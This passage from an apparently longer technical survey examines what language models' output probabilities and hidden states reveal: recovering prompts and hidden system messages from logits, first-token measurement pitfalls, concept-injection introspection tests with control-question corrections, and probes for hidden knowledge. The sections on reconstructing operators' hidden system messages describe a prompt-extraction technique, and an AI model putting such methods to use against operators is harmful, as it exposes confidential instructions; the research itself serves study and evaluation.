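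Morris and colleagues also replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the next-token distributions at increasing distances from the change. The KL divergence fell towards zero, but many of the stored digits of the probabilities still differed, mainly among unlikely tokens, which barely affect KL divergence. The original and altered passages were therefore distinguishable, but showing that such differences can identify words requires a reader that recovers the words from them.

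When a prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* appeared, the reader reconstructed a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The model's probabilities did not favour either title. The reader is itself a language model and fills gaps with plausible text, so partial matches overstate how much it found in the probabilities. Even a reader that ignored its input and always wrote a typical instruction would get some words right, but exact matches on long prompts are much harder to explain as guesses.

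Nazir and colleagues gave their reader the distributions from several positions in the reply, using the linear recovery theorem to compress each one. Its exact recovery rates for Llama 2 Chat, in per cent, rose with the number of generation steps:

| Type of prompt | 1 step | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 24.3 | 40.5 | 51.1 |
| Programming tasks | 3.2 | 23.4 | 60.5 |
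| Conversational requests (Anthropic's HH data) | 1.5 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

The reader in the last column trained on 32 steps, and the readers in the other two columns trained on the number shown. The first column shows how much a reader's success depends on its training. The same model processed all three kinds of prompt, but from one step the reader recovered about a quarter of the familiar prompts and almost none of the others. The 1.5% figure therefore doesn't show that the first distribution held little information about conversational requests.

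Rates were lower for the newer Llama 3 Instruct (30.2% with 16 steps and 32.6% with 32) than for Llama 2 Chat (40.5% and 45.4%). Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes prompts harder to recover. But their reader for Llama 3 made half as many passes through its training data as the one for Llama 2, so the comparison can't show whether post-training caused the difference.

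### More logits or more steps?

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, varied the number of visible logits and the number of output tokens independently. They used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and prompts of one to three random tokens. Instead of training a reader, they ran a computer search with full access to the model's weights. These are the percentages of prompts that the search recovered exactly:

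| Visible at each position | 1 output token | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 logit | 1.6 | 11.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 47.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 25 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

Using more positions can largely make up for a short list of logits at each one. A total of 25 logits gives 54.7% if they all come from one position, 47.1% if five come from each of five positions, and 43.8% if one comes from each of 25. The advantage of a longer list grows with the total number of logits. A total of 100 gives 91.8% if they all come from one position and 69.0% if one comes from each of 100.

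In the bottom row, recovery gets worse as the output gets longer, although a longer output can only add information. The loss must therefore come from the search, which was limited to 1,000 iterations and became harder with more positions to match. Skapars and colleagues point out that a failed search is ambiguous, since a matching prompt may exist that the search did not find. Failures on longer prompts are ambiguous in the same way. With the full distribution at one position and up to 100,000 iterations, the search recovered 13.6% of ten-token prompts on TinyStories-33M and none on the much larger Qwen-2.5-3B. It was least successful with tokens in the middle of a prompt, and it recovered natural sentences more often than random ones.

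Here, 100 logits, or 0.2% of the vocabulary, worked almost as well as the full distribution. With Llama 2, however, Morris and colleagues had found that recovery stayed poor until nearly the whole distribution was visible. Their prompts were much longer, which is one reason they would need more logits. Also, the model they used to recover prompts was trained on complete distributions but tested on ones with most entries blanked out. It may have failed because this input was unfamiliar, even where the remaining entries held enough information. How much a given k reveals therefore depends on the prompt's length and the method used to recover it.

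### Words that appear only at later steps

For a few prompts, Nazir and colleagues recorded at each step how much probability the reader gave to each prompt word as it received more of the reply. Many words were recoverable almost immediately, but "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after several steps. In some cases the reader could infer the word from the text of the reply, as it could with "afraid" once the model had written "fear". The connection was less direct for "felt", which became recoverable when the model wrote "have". Clues of this kind in the text may also explain much of the improvement on programming tasks, because a chat model often begins by restating the task.

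Even though evidence of "afraid" appeared late in the output distributions, the model had processed the word before it produced its first output token, because attention cannot draw on later positions and so the hidden states at "afraid" were already complete. Greedy decoding added no outside information, since the prompt and the weights determined every token of the reply. Whatever the later distributions revealed about "afraid" must have come from those early states, directly or through the words the model had written since.

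A researcher who looked only at the first token would have found no usable trace of a word that the model had processed and would soon use. The information may not have reached the last hidden state at the first reply position, because the model did not need it yet, or it may have been there in a form that the reader could not use. The recovery experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. If a probe trained on that hidden state to detect one particular word succeeded where the reader had failed, it would show that the information was there.

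### Hidden system messages

Readers have had much less success with system messages, which users normally don't see. Nazir and colleagues tested two collections of real system messages on Llama 2 Chat, always asking "Who are you?". They scored the results by token F1, which combines the share of guessed tokens that are in the message with the share of the message's tokens that the reader found. The best reader scored 38.3 and 34.1 out of 100 on the two collections, compared with 88.9 on ordinary instructions. After further training on 50 messages from each collection, the scores rose to 50.7 and 43.7, although the second figure comes from only 29 test messages.

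Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested 500 artificial system messages on the same model. A one-step reader of the type Morris and colleagues introduced recovered none exactly and had a token F1 of 41.8. Readers that received only the text of replies to eight different questions did better. The best of them had a token F1 of 53.3 and recovered two messages exactly. A GPT-4o judge scored its guesses at 94.2 and the one-step reader's at 21.6. The text-only reader had evidently recovered most of the content of the messages while getting the wording wrong.

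Nazir and colleagues attribute the low scores to post-training that discourages models from revealing their system messages. Ye and colleagues point instead to the messages, which are long and set several requirements at once, such as a role, a tone and a field of knowledge. Both explanations may be right, but part of the difficulty lay with the reader, because scores improved after it was trained on 50 more examples, while Llama 2 Chat stayed the same. The choice of question also matters. A rule about refunds may have little effect on the answer to "Who are you?", whereas more of a message's rules can affect the replies to eight varied questions.

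### Does a recovered prompt count as an instruction?

If someone can recover a prompt from a model's output probabilities, the prompt has affected those probabilities, so the model has used it in the weakest sense. But the effect may consist of tiny changes to the probabilities of thousands of tokens that the model will never write, which is very different from treating the prompt as an instruction.

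The instruction "Reply in French" and the question "How many words are there in 'Reply in French'?" both change the next-token distribution, and a good reader might recover each prompt word for word. If it did, its score would be perfect in both cases, because the score measures whether the words match, not what the model did with them. But only the first prompt asks for a French reply, and a competent model would answer the second with "three". Similarly, probes in the image experiments could decode the target's colour from the logits, although in practice the colour did not change how likely the model was to answer "yes".

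Poor recovery also does not show that a model ignored an instruction. Many differently worded system messages would make a model behave in nearly the same way, so a model can follow one closely without anyone being able to tell from its outputs which one it received. A reader could then identify the behaviour the operator asked for without ever finding the exact words.

To study instructions in particular, a researcher would have to keep the words the same, vary whether they function as an instruction, and train a classifier to tell the two cases apart. The readers described here instead learned to reproduce the text of a prompt, and their training did not include examples of the same words used both as an instruction and otherwise.

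## Does a shift in the first token's logits show recognition?

A quick way to test whether a model registered something is to ask it a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question and read the probabilities at the first token of the reply. If an added instruction, or an edit to the hidden states, moves the logit margin towards "yes", a researcher may conclude that the model recognised the change. But the first token may not match the answer the model would write. Even if it does, the instruction or edit might have moved the model towards "yes" on any question.

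### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The usual first-token method for multiple-choice tests compares the logprobs of the option letters and takes the letter with the highest as the model's answer, even if the model would not have begun its reply with a letter. Suppose a model would open with "Sure" 96% of the time, with "C" 2% and with "A" 1%. The method records C, but that ranking only describes the rare replies that open with a bare letter. After "Sure", the model may well choose A.

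*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token answers with written answers in six chat models, all long superseded. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the larger Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to half of the survey questions, while the first-token method still yielded an option for each. Llama 2 7B also refused every question on moral scenarios in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

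Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, repeated the comparison on MMLU and added Gemma 7B, which had the highest mismatch there. In both studies the prompt told the models to give only a single letter:

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
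| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

A researcher who relied on Gemma's first token would have missed two fifths of the correct answers it gave in text. These rates are weak evidence about current models, which follow format instructions far better, but the causes of the mismatch between first token and text answer apply to language models generally.

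One cause is a standing preference for certain labels. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 2 7B's first-token answers changed more than its written ones. The entropy of its answers, which is 0 bits if the model always chooses the same option and 2 bits if it chooses all four equally often, was 1.04 for the first token and 0.68 for the text. Mistral's was 0.52 for both. The prompt can also create a preference. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. With an instruction to start with a letter, the first token favoured C 32% of the time. A fixed label preference has little effect on a comparison with and without an instruction, because subtracting one reading from the other cancels it.

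Different wordings of an answer also compete for probability. Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading the second or third token instead. This made the results slightly more consistent, but still less so than the text. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Suppose the probabilities are 30% for "Yes", 15% for "yes", 10% for "yes" with a leading space and 40% for "No". The most likely single token is "No", but the model is more likely to answer yes. The remedy is to add up the variants before computing the margin:

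margin = log(total probability of the "yes" tokens) − log(total probability of the "no" tokens)

Researchers can avoid preambles by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "The answer is", and reading the next token. The result shows how the model would continue an opening that it might never have written itself.

### How little room a tuned model leaves

Recent chat models can put almost all their probability on a single first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured the probabilities several models gave to the first meaningful token of their answers to school maths problems, skipping spaces and the markers that open a reasoning section. Gemma4-31B-it, a version of Google's Gemma 4 tuned to follow instructions, gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. The twentieth most likely had about 3 in 10 million.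 Qwen3.6-27B gave its top token 0.974. Before instruction tuning, the Gemma model spread its probability much more widely. In a smaller Qwen model, the top token's probability rose steadily during reinforcement learning.

Most of these openers are words such as "First" or "Let", which carry almost no information about the solution. When Kim and No forced Gemma4-31B-it to begin with its twentieth most likely token, it solved 96.63% of the problems, compared with 96.66% when it began with its most likely token. The large gap in probability between these tokens therefore reflects how the model usually starts a reply and is a poor guide to what it can go on to say.

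It also makes real changes hard to see. If an instruction raised the logit of that twentieth token by 5, the token would become about 150 times as likely but would still appear in only about one reply in 20,000. Its probability to two decimals would be 0.00% both before and after, so the rise would be visible only in its logprob. The logit would have to rise by about 15 for the token to become as likely as the top opener. These figures don't apply exactly to a yes-or-no question, which has different openers, but the starting probability of "yes" can be just as small.

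### Asking a model about an injected concept

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a model's probabilities and hidden states revealed information that contradicted its text. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and a method called concept injection, which Anthropic researchers had earlier tried on Claude models. To inject "cats", they compared the model's hidden states for "Please talk about cats" with those for "Please talk about anything". They took the main direction of difference, called a steering vector, and added it to the hidden states in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first message and a preset reply. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

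The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection, so the injection could affect the answer only through attention to the altered states. The researchers started the answer with "The answer is", so the model could not add a preamble, and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

Averaged over nine concepts, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model almost always denied the injection in its text. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can use its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Anthropic's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues summarize the work in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* and give the effect of injection as +4.4 logits when the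 prompt includes the document. The rounded percentages imply an effect of about +0.4 logits when it doesn't.

Using the logit lens, the researchers tracked the combined probability of five tokens for "yes", including capitalised forms and the Chinese 是. The gap between injected and uninjected runs opened around layer 48 and was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection when the prompt included the document. The gap shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The model may have computed a fairly accurate answer and then suppressed it, but the final layers may also have been removing a general tendency towards "yes" along with the correct signal. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier post by vgel, noted that "yes" also rose in the later layers without any injection, though less. The logit lens can also mislead, as Belrose and colleagues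 found in other models.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states identified which concept they had injected. They showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, reshuffled between trials, asked for a number, and read the scores of the digits through the logit lens at layer 62. They measured the result as mutual information, which is 0 bits if the predicted concept is unrelated to the injected one and 3.17 bits if the prediction always identifies the injected concept. The document raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, but accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document, the predicted concept was "programming" in almost every trial where "programming" had been injected, but also in 43% of all trials. When "bread" was injected, it was predicted no more often than its background rate.

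The effect of the document depended on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where 50% is chance, mostly because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. In Qwen2.5-72B, it raised accuracy from about 55% to 88.6%. If a model denies an injection under one prompt, another prompt may still elicit the information.

### The same shift on unrelated questions

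An injection could also raise the logit of "yes" without recognition. Later layers receive hidden states unlike those they normally process, and this may disturb the answer to every question in the same way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers injected a concept into the hidden states of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, with YES or NO as the possible answers. Without an injection, the logit margin between YES and NO was −3.96, a strong preference for NO. The researchers subtracted this baseline and counted any remaining shift towards YES as a detection. For the strongest injections in the first layer, this gave an accuracy of 97.3%.

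They then repeated the injections but asked factual questions to which the answer was plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For the strongest first-layer injections, the margin rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by −0.01 on average. Injections from layer 8 onwards moved both margins slightly towards NO on average, again by almost the same amount. The apparent detection was therefore entirely a general shift. This shift would rarely have changed the model's written answer, since a rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves NO ahead.

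Checking only whether the model answers yes to a control question can miss a general shift toward yes. *Introspection or confusion?*, a blog post about Mistral 22B and smaller models, describes a range of injection strengths at which Mistral answered yes to "Do you detect an injected thought?" and no to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". As the injection grew stronger, the margin of the yes logit over the no logit rose in the same pattern for both questions. It crossed zero first for the detection question, so the answers alone looked like successful detection.

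### The control-question correction

The remedy is to subtract the shift on unrelated questions from the shift on the target question. Write m for the logit margin, with the subscript 1 for readings with the intervention and 0 for readings without it. Then

net shift = [m₁(target) − m₀(target)] − average of [m₁(control) − m₀(control)]

where the average is over the control questions. Suppose an injection moves the target margin from −4.0 to −1.0, a shift of +3.0, and moves the control margins from −4.2 to −1.4 on average, a shift of +2.8. The net shift is +0.2. Anyone who measured only the target question would have overstated the specific effect fifteenfold.

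We can interpret the +0.2 difference only if we know how much the control shifts vary. A target shift of 3.0 is unremarkable if the individual control questions shifted by 2.0 to 3.6, but it stands out if they all shifted by 2.75 to 2.85. In the second case, the model may have responded to the injection specifically.

The same correction applies to instructions. To test whether a model recognizes the instruction "reply in French", the target question could ask whether the system message requests French, and the controls could ask about requests that the message does not contain. A model that answers YES to everything would get the target question right but the controls wrong.

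The formula uses logits because changes in percentage depend heavily on the starting probability. A shift of +3 raises a "yes" probability of 30% to about 90%, but raises one of 0.001% to only 0.02%. *Introspection or entropy?*, another blog post, makes this argument and applies the correction to 14 open models. The average net shift was +0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. Individual models ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

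A failure to detect should give a value near zero, so a large negative value is hard to interpret that way. The post's other results suggest an explanation. Injection tended to pull margins towards zero from both sides, so questions with a confident NO moved towards YES, and those with a confident YES, such as whether the Earth is round, often moved towards NO. If an injection removes a quarter of every margin, for example, a target question that starts at −4 moves by +1 and a control that starts at −12 moves by +3. The net shift is then −2, even though the injection affected both in the same way. If the starting margins were swapped, the net shift would be +2 and could be mistaken for recognition. Control questions should therefore start from roughly the same margin as the target question.

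### Does the objection reach the Qwen experiment?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 34 control questions. Sixteen had an obvious answer of no, eight had an obvious answer of yes, six were debatable, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and four were about facts that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on the obvious questions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if the probability of "yes" on a control question started at 0.001%, the same +4.4 logits that raised it to 39.9% on the target question would raise it to only about 0.08%.

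The paper plots the logit shifts but states its control results in percentage points. vgel's earlier post gives raw probabilities for two concepts, which are enough for a rough calculation of the margins:

| Question | Concept | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought? (no document) | cat | 0.150% | 0.522% | +1.3 |
| Injected thought? (no document) | bread | 0.150% | 0.193% | +0.3 |
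| Injected thought? (with document) | cat | 0.757% | 53.125% | +5.0 |
| Injected thought? (with document) | bread | 0.757% | 20.215% | +3.5 |
| Obvious no (with document) | cat | 0.001% | 0.005% | about +1.6 |
| Obvious no (with document) | bread | 0.001% | 0.003% | about +1.1 |

With the document, the net shift is about +3.4 for "cat" and +2.4 for "bread". The control probabilities have only one significant digit, but the least favourable rounding still leaves +2.6 and +1.6. These probabilities are also averages over many questions, and some questions probably shifted more than the average suggests. Still, a general push towards "yes" like the one Hahami and colleagues found would explain only about a third of the effect.

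A uniform pull towards zero does not explain the rest. The control margins started near −11.5 and the target margin near −4.9, so shrinking each by the same fraction would have moved the controls further than the target, but the controls moved much less.

Without the document, the shift is faint (+1.3 for "cat" and +0.3 for "bread") and no larger than the shifts on the control questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the controls included the document, but on its own a rise from 0.150% to 0.522% is weak evidence of hidden detection.

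The objection also partly applies to questions on which the model is unsure. vgel dropped any control question to which the model gave "yes" a probability above 1% without an injection. The later paper included four confusing questions of this kind, and under the same description of the injection, their "yes" probability changed by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions it changed more than the target question's did, though not with the document, where the target's changed by 39.1 points. Perhaps injection has a larger effect wherever the model is uncertain, and the document works partly by making the model uncertain about injected thoughts. This could be tested with control questions that have the same starting margin as the target.

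Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. Percentage-point changes can be compared fairly here because the question and the starting probability of "yes" stay the same. Random vectors raised that probability by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The size of the disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, but a meaningful vector could still favour "yes" for reasons unrelated to detection.

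The list of nine concepts is the strongest part of the study, because a general push towards "yes" couldn't select the right number from a shuffled list. In *Introspection or entropy?*, by contrast, models shifted towards YES about equally whether they were asked about the injected concept, such as oceans, or a very different one, such as masquerades. In a comment on that post, vgel pointed out that the test left the steering vector on while the model answered. That adds noise to the answer, and *Latent Introspection* avoided it by removing the vector before the question. The post's −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model therefore doesn't contradict the calculation above.

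### Closer control questions

"Is the Earth flat?" has little in common with a question about injected thoughts, so using it as a control may miss a bias that affects only questions about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used much closer controls. They injected 821 concepts into two far larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and left the steering on during the reply. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in any of the runs without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). In runs with an injection, the share of usable replies that claimed a detection reached 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama at the best layer.

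Qwen showed little general bias towards yes on blunt factual questions. But at many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where it seldom said yes about another model, it said yes to the real question more often than to any of these controls. So a bias towards accepting strange claims about minds doesn't explain the whole effect at those layers, but it could explain much of it elsewhere.

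Lederman and Mahowald also applied the logit lens to trials in which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection, a margin shift of about 2 to 7 logits. Later layers suppressed this shift, as in the smaller Qwen model. Injection lowered the ratio on plain questions with the answer no, so subtracting the control shift makes the net effect larger. The closer controls would make the comparison more convincing, since the plain questions had already not revealed the bias in the models' text.

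Even a shift that survives every control may show only that the model responds to something unusual. About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple", whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content. They think a test like the list of nine concepts shows that the injected information persists, but not that the model recognises it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The concept was decodable at layer 62 and the injection affected the output, but neither result requires the model to represent that someone had altered its hidden states.

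### What a net shift of zero can miss

The net shift in Llama-3.1-8B was zero, yet the same model's outputs carried clear information about the injections. Hahami and colleagues showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one had the injected thought. The logits of the ten numbers identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In another test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which was stronger. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% by chance. They moved the injection through all ten positions in the first test and swapped the strengths in the second, so a preference for a particular number could not produce these scores. A general push towards YES could not produce them either.

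Both abilities required injection at an early layer and fell to chance when the injection came later. So the injection was distinguishable and affected the model's choice of sentence, but the corrected yes-or-no margin didn't show this because the yes-or-no question was the wrong way to test for it.

The sentence test may not show recognition either. An injected sentence could attract more attention, which might make the model more likely to answer any question about the ten sentences with that sentence's number. A matching control would make the same injections but ask something unrelated, such as which sentence is the saddest. If the model still chose the injected sentence, its success on the original test would show that the injection had affected its answer, but not that it had understood the question about injected thoughts.

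## Do probes find more than output probabilities do?

When a model gives a wrong answer, or its logit margin barely responds to a change in the prompt, a probe may still find the missing information in the hidden states. Some researchers have concluded from this that language models represent more than their outputs show. How much more the probe finds depends heavily on which output measurement it is compared with. In the best-known studies, the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the output scores involved no training.

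### Evidence for hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether a model's computations reveal that its answer is wrong. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong, then compared how well a linear probe on the hidden state at a single token and several other methods predicted the label. Some of the other methods used only outputs, such as the average or lowest logit among the answer's tokens. For another, P(True), the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of "True".

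The choice of token mattered a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", and probes worked best at the last token of that word. The AUCs for separating right answers from wrong ones were:

| Model and task | Best output measure | Probe at the reply's last token | Probe at the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
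| Mistral 7B Instruct, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

At the exact answer, the probe outperformed the best output measure in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.33. At the last token of the reply, it did worse than the best output measure in two of the six, so a researcher who probed only there could have concluded that output measures find more than probes do on those tasks.

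Probes trained on one dataset usually beat chance on the others, but the lowest logit in the exact answer, which needs no training, did about as well. The probes generally did better than this logit only when the training and test tasks called for similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues infer that models represent truth differently for different skills. The probes may also have learned what wrong answers look like in their training dataset.

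A further test used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. For some groups of questions that Mistral usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points compared with greedy decoding, a random choice and a majority vote. None of these methods ranks the finished answers by probability, so the result shows that hidden states contain more information than the text of the replies, but not whether they contain more than the output probabilities.

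Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a definition. For each question, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, score both, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

An external score uses only token probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. The researchers tried three external scores: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on about 2,000 separate questions, using the model's hidden state for each question together with a proposed answer.

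One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. With two correct and four incorrect answers there are eight pairs, and Gemma 2 9B ranked them as follows:

| Score | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
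| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

Over about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. For example, if the external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% higher K would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. P(True) was the best external score for every model and type of question, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without it.

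On 9% of the questions, the model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one after the researchers added it to the list by hand. The finding is therefore about recognising a supplied answer, which can be much easier than recalling it.

The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, including classifiers trained on the full output distribution. The experiment could not show this, because Gekhman and colleagues tested only three fixed formulas for the external score. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on how far this probe exceeds the best possible output-based score, and the true difference could be much smaller.

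Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, checked for a similar gap in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For rare facts, a classifier using the models' hidden states separated right from wrong with a score of 84%, but the models expressed only 54% of these facts in their answers. The gap narrowed as the models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The difference between the two figures does not measure the amount of hidden knowledge, because one is a classifier's score and the other is the share of facts expressed in answers.

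### A model that answers YES every time

A researcher can find out where the information gets lost by following one judgement from the hidden states through the logits to the written answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this with logic problems in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They used 600 sets of premises, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each set came with a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually a switch between positive and negative. They asked the model whether a given conclusion followed and told it to answer with one word, YES or NO.

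Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe still ranked the conclusions by validity with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure, so the probe could not succeed by memorising structures.

The model's margin between YES and NO reached an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The written answers don't reflect this ranking because every margin was above zero, the point where the answer switches between YES and NO. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above that point.

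Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has 2.5. The valid conclusion has the larger margin, but the model answers YES to both because both margins are positive. Raising the threshold for YES from zero to 2.93 would classify both correctly. Villuri and colleagues fitted this threshold on 29 structures at a time and got a value of about 2.93, which raised accuracy on the structures left out from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and it requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

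Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the switching point to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC hardly changed (0.880 without examples and 0.893 with them, on the same trials), so the examples mainly moved the margins towards the switching point and did little to improve the model's ranking of conclusions. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve, so reasoning must also have improved the model's judgement.

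The researchers also tested five models with different wordings, answer labels and option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC changed far less. A low score on a yes-or-no test may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold for that prompt.

Larger models mostly didn't have this problem:

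| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the YES-NO margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

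The 8B model's margins were fine, but it did worse than the 4B model in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage at this size is 0.008 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.0189), which is barely distinguishable from zero. A small average advantage can still be useful in particular cases. The probe correctly judged 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

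Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. This is convincing for comparisons between a probe and the text of an answer. It does not explain the gaps that Orgad and Gekhman measured, because AUC and K depend only on how a score ranks the answers, not on any threshold. Villuri's comparable figures are the probe's advantages of 0.076, 0.010 and 0.008. These are small, but they come from judging a logical conclusion, which may differ from recalling an obscure fact.

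### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When the written answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe leads to one of three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different threshold, or examples that move the margins |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low, close to the margin's | Nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

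Qwen3-0.6B's failure was mainly miscalibration and, to a small extent, concealment. The researchers measured how well the margin's direction in the last hidden state separates valid from invalid conclusions. This direction achieved 75% of the best probe direction's separation in the 0.6B model and equaled it in the 4B model. On a second task, about routes through a grid, the researchers diagnosed absence for the longer routes.

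When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options, which means the margin ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but reversing the margin's sign would raise the AUC to 0.97. An AUC far below 0.5 is therefore evidence that the margin carries information about validity, even though the model's answers are worse than guesses.

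The diagnosis of absence also means only that linear probes, each reading one layer at one position, did not find the information. Such a probe would have missed the belief states in the Random-Random-XOR experiment.

### The margin is one direction among thousands

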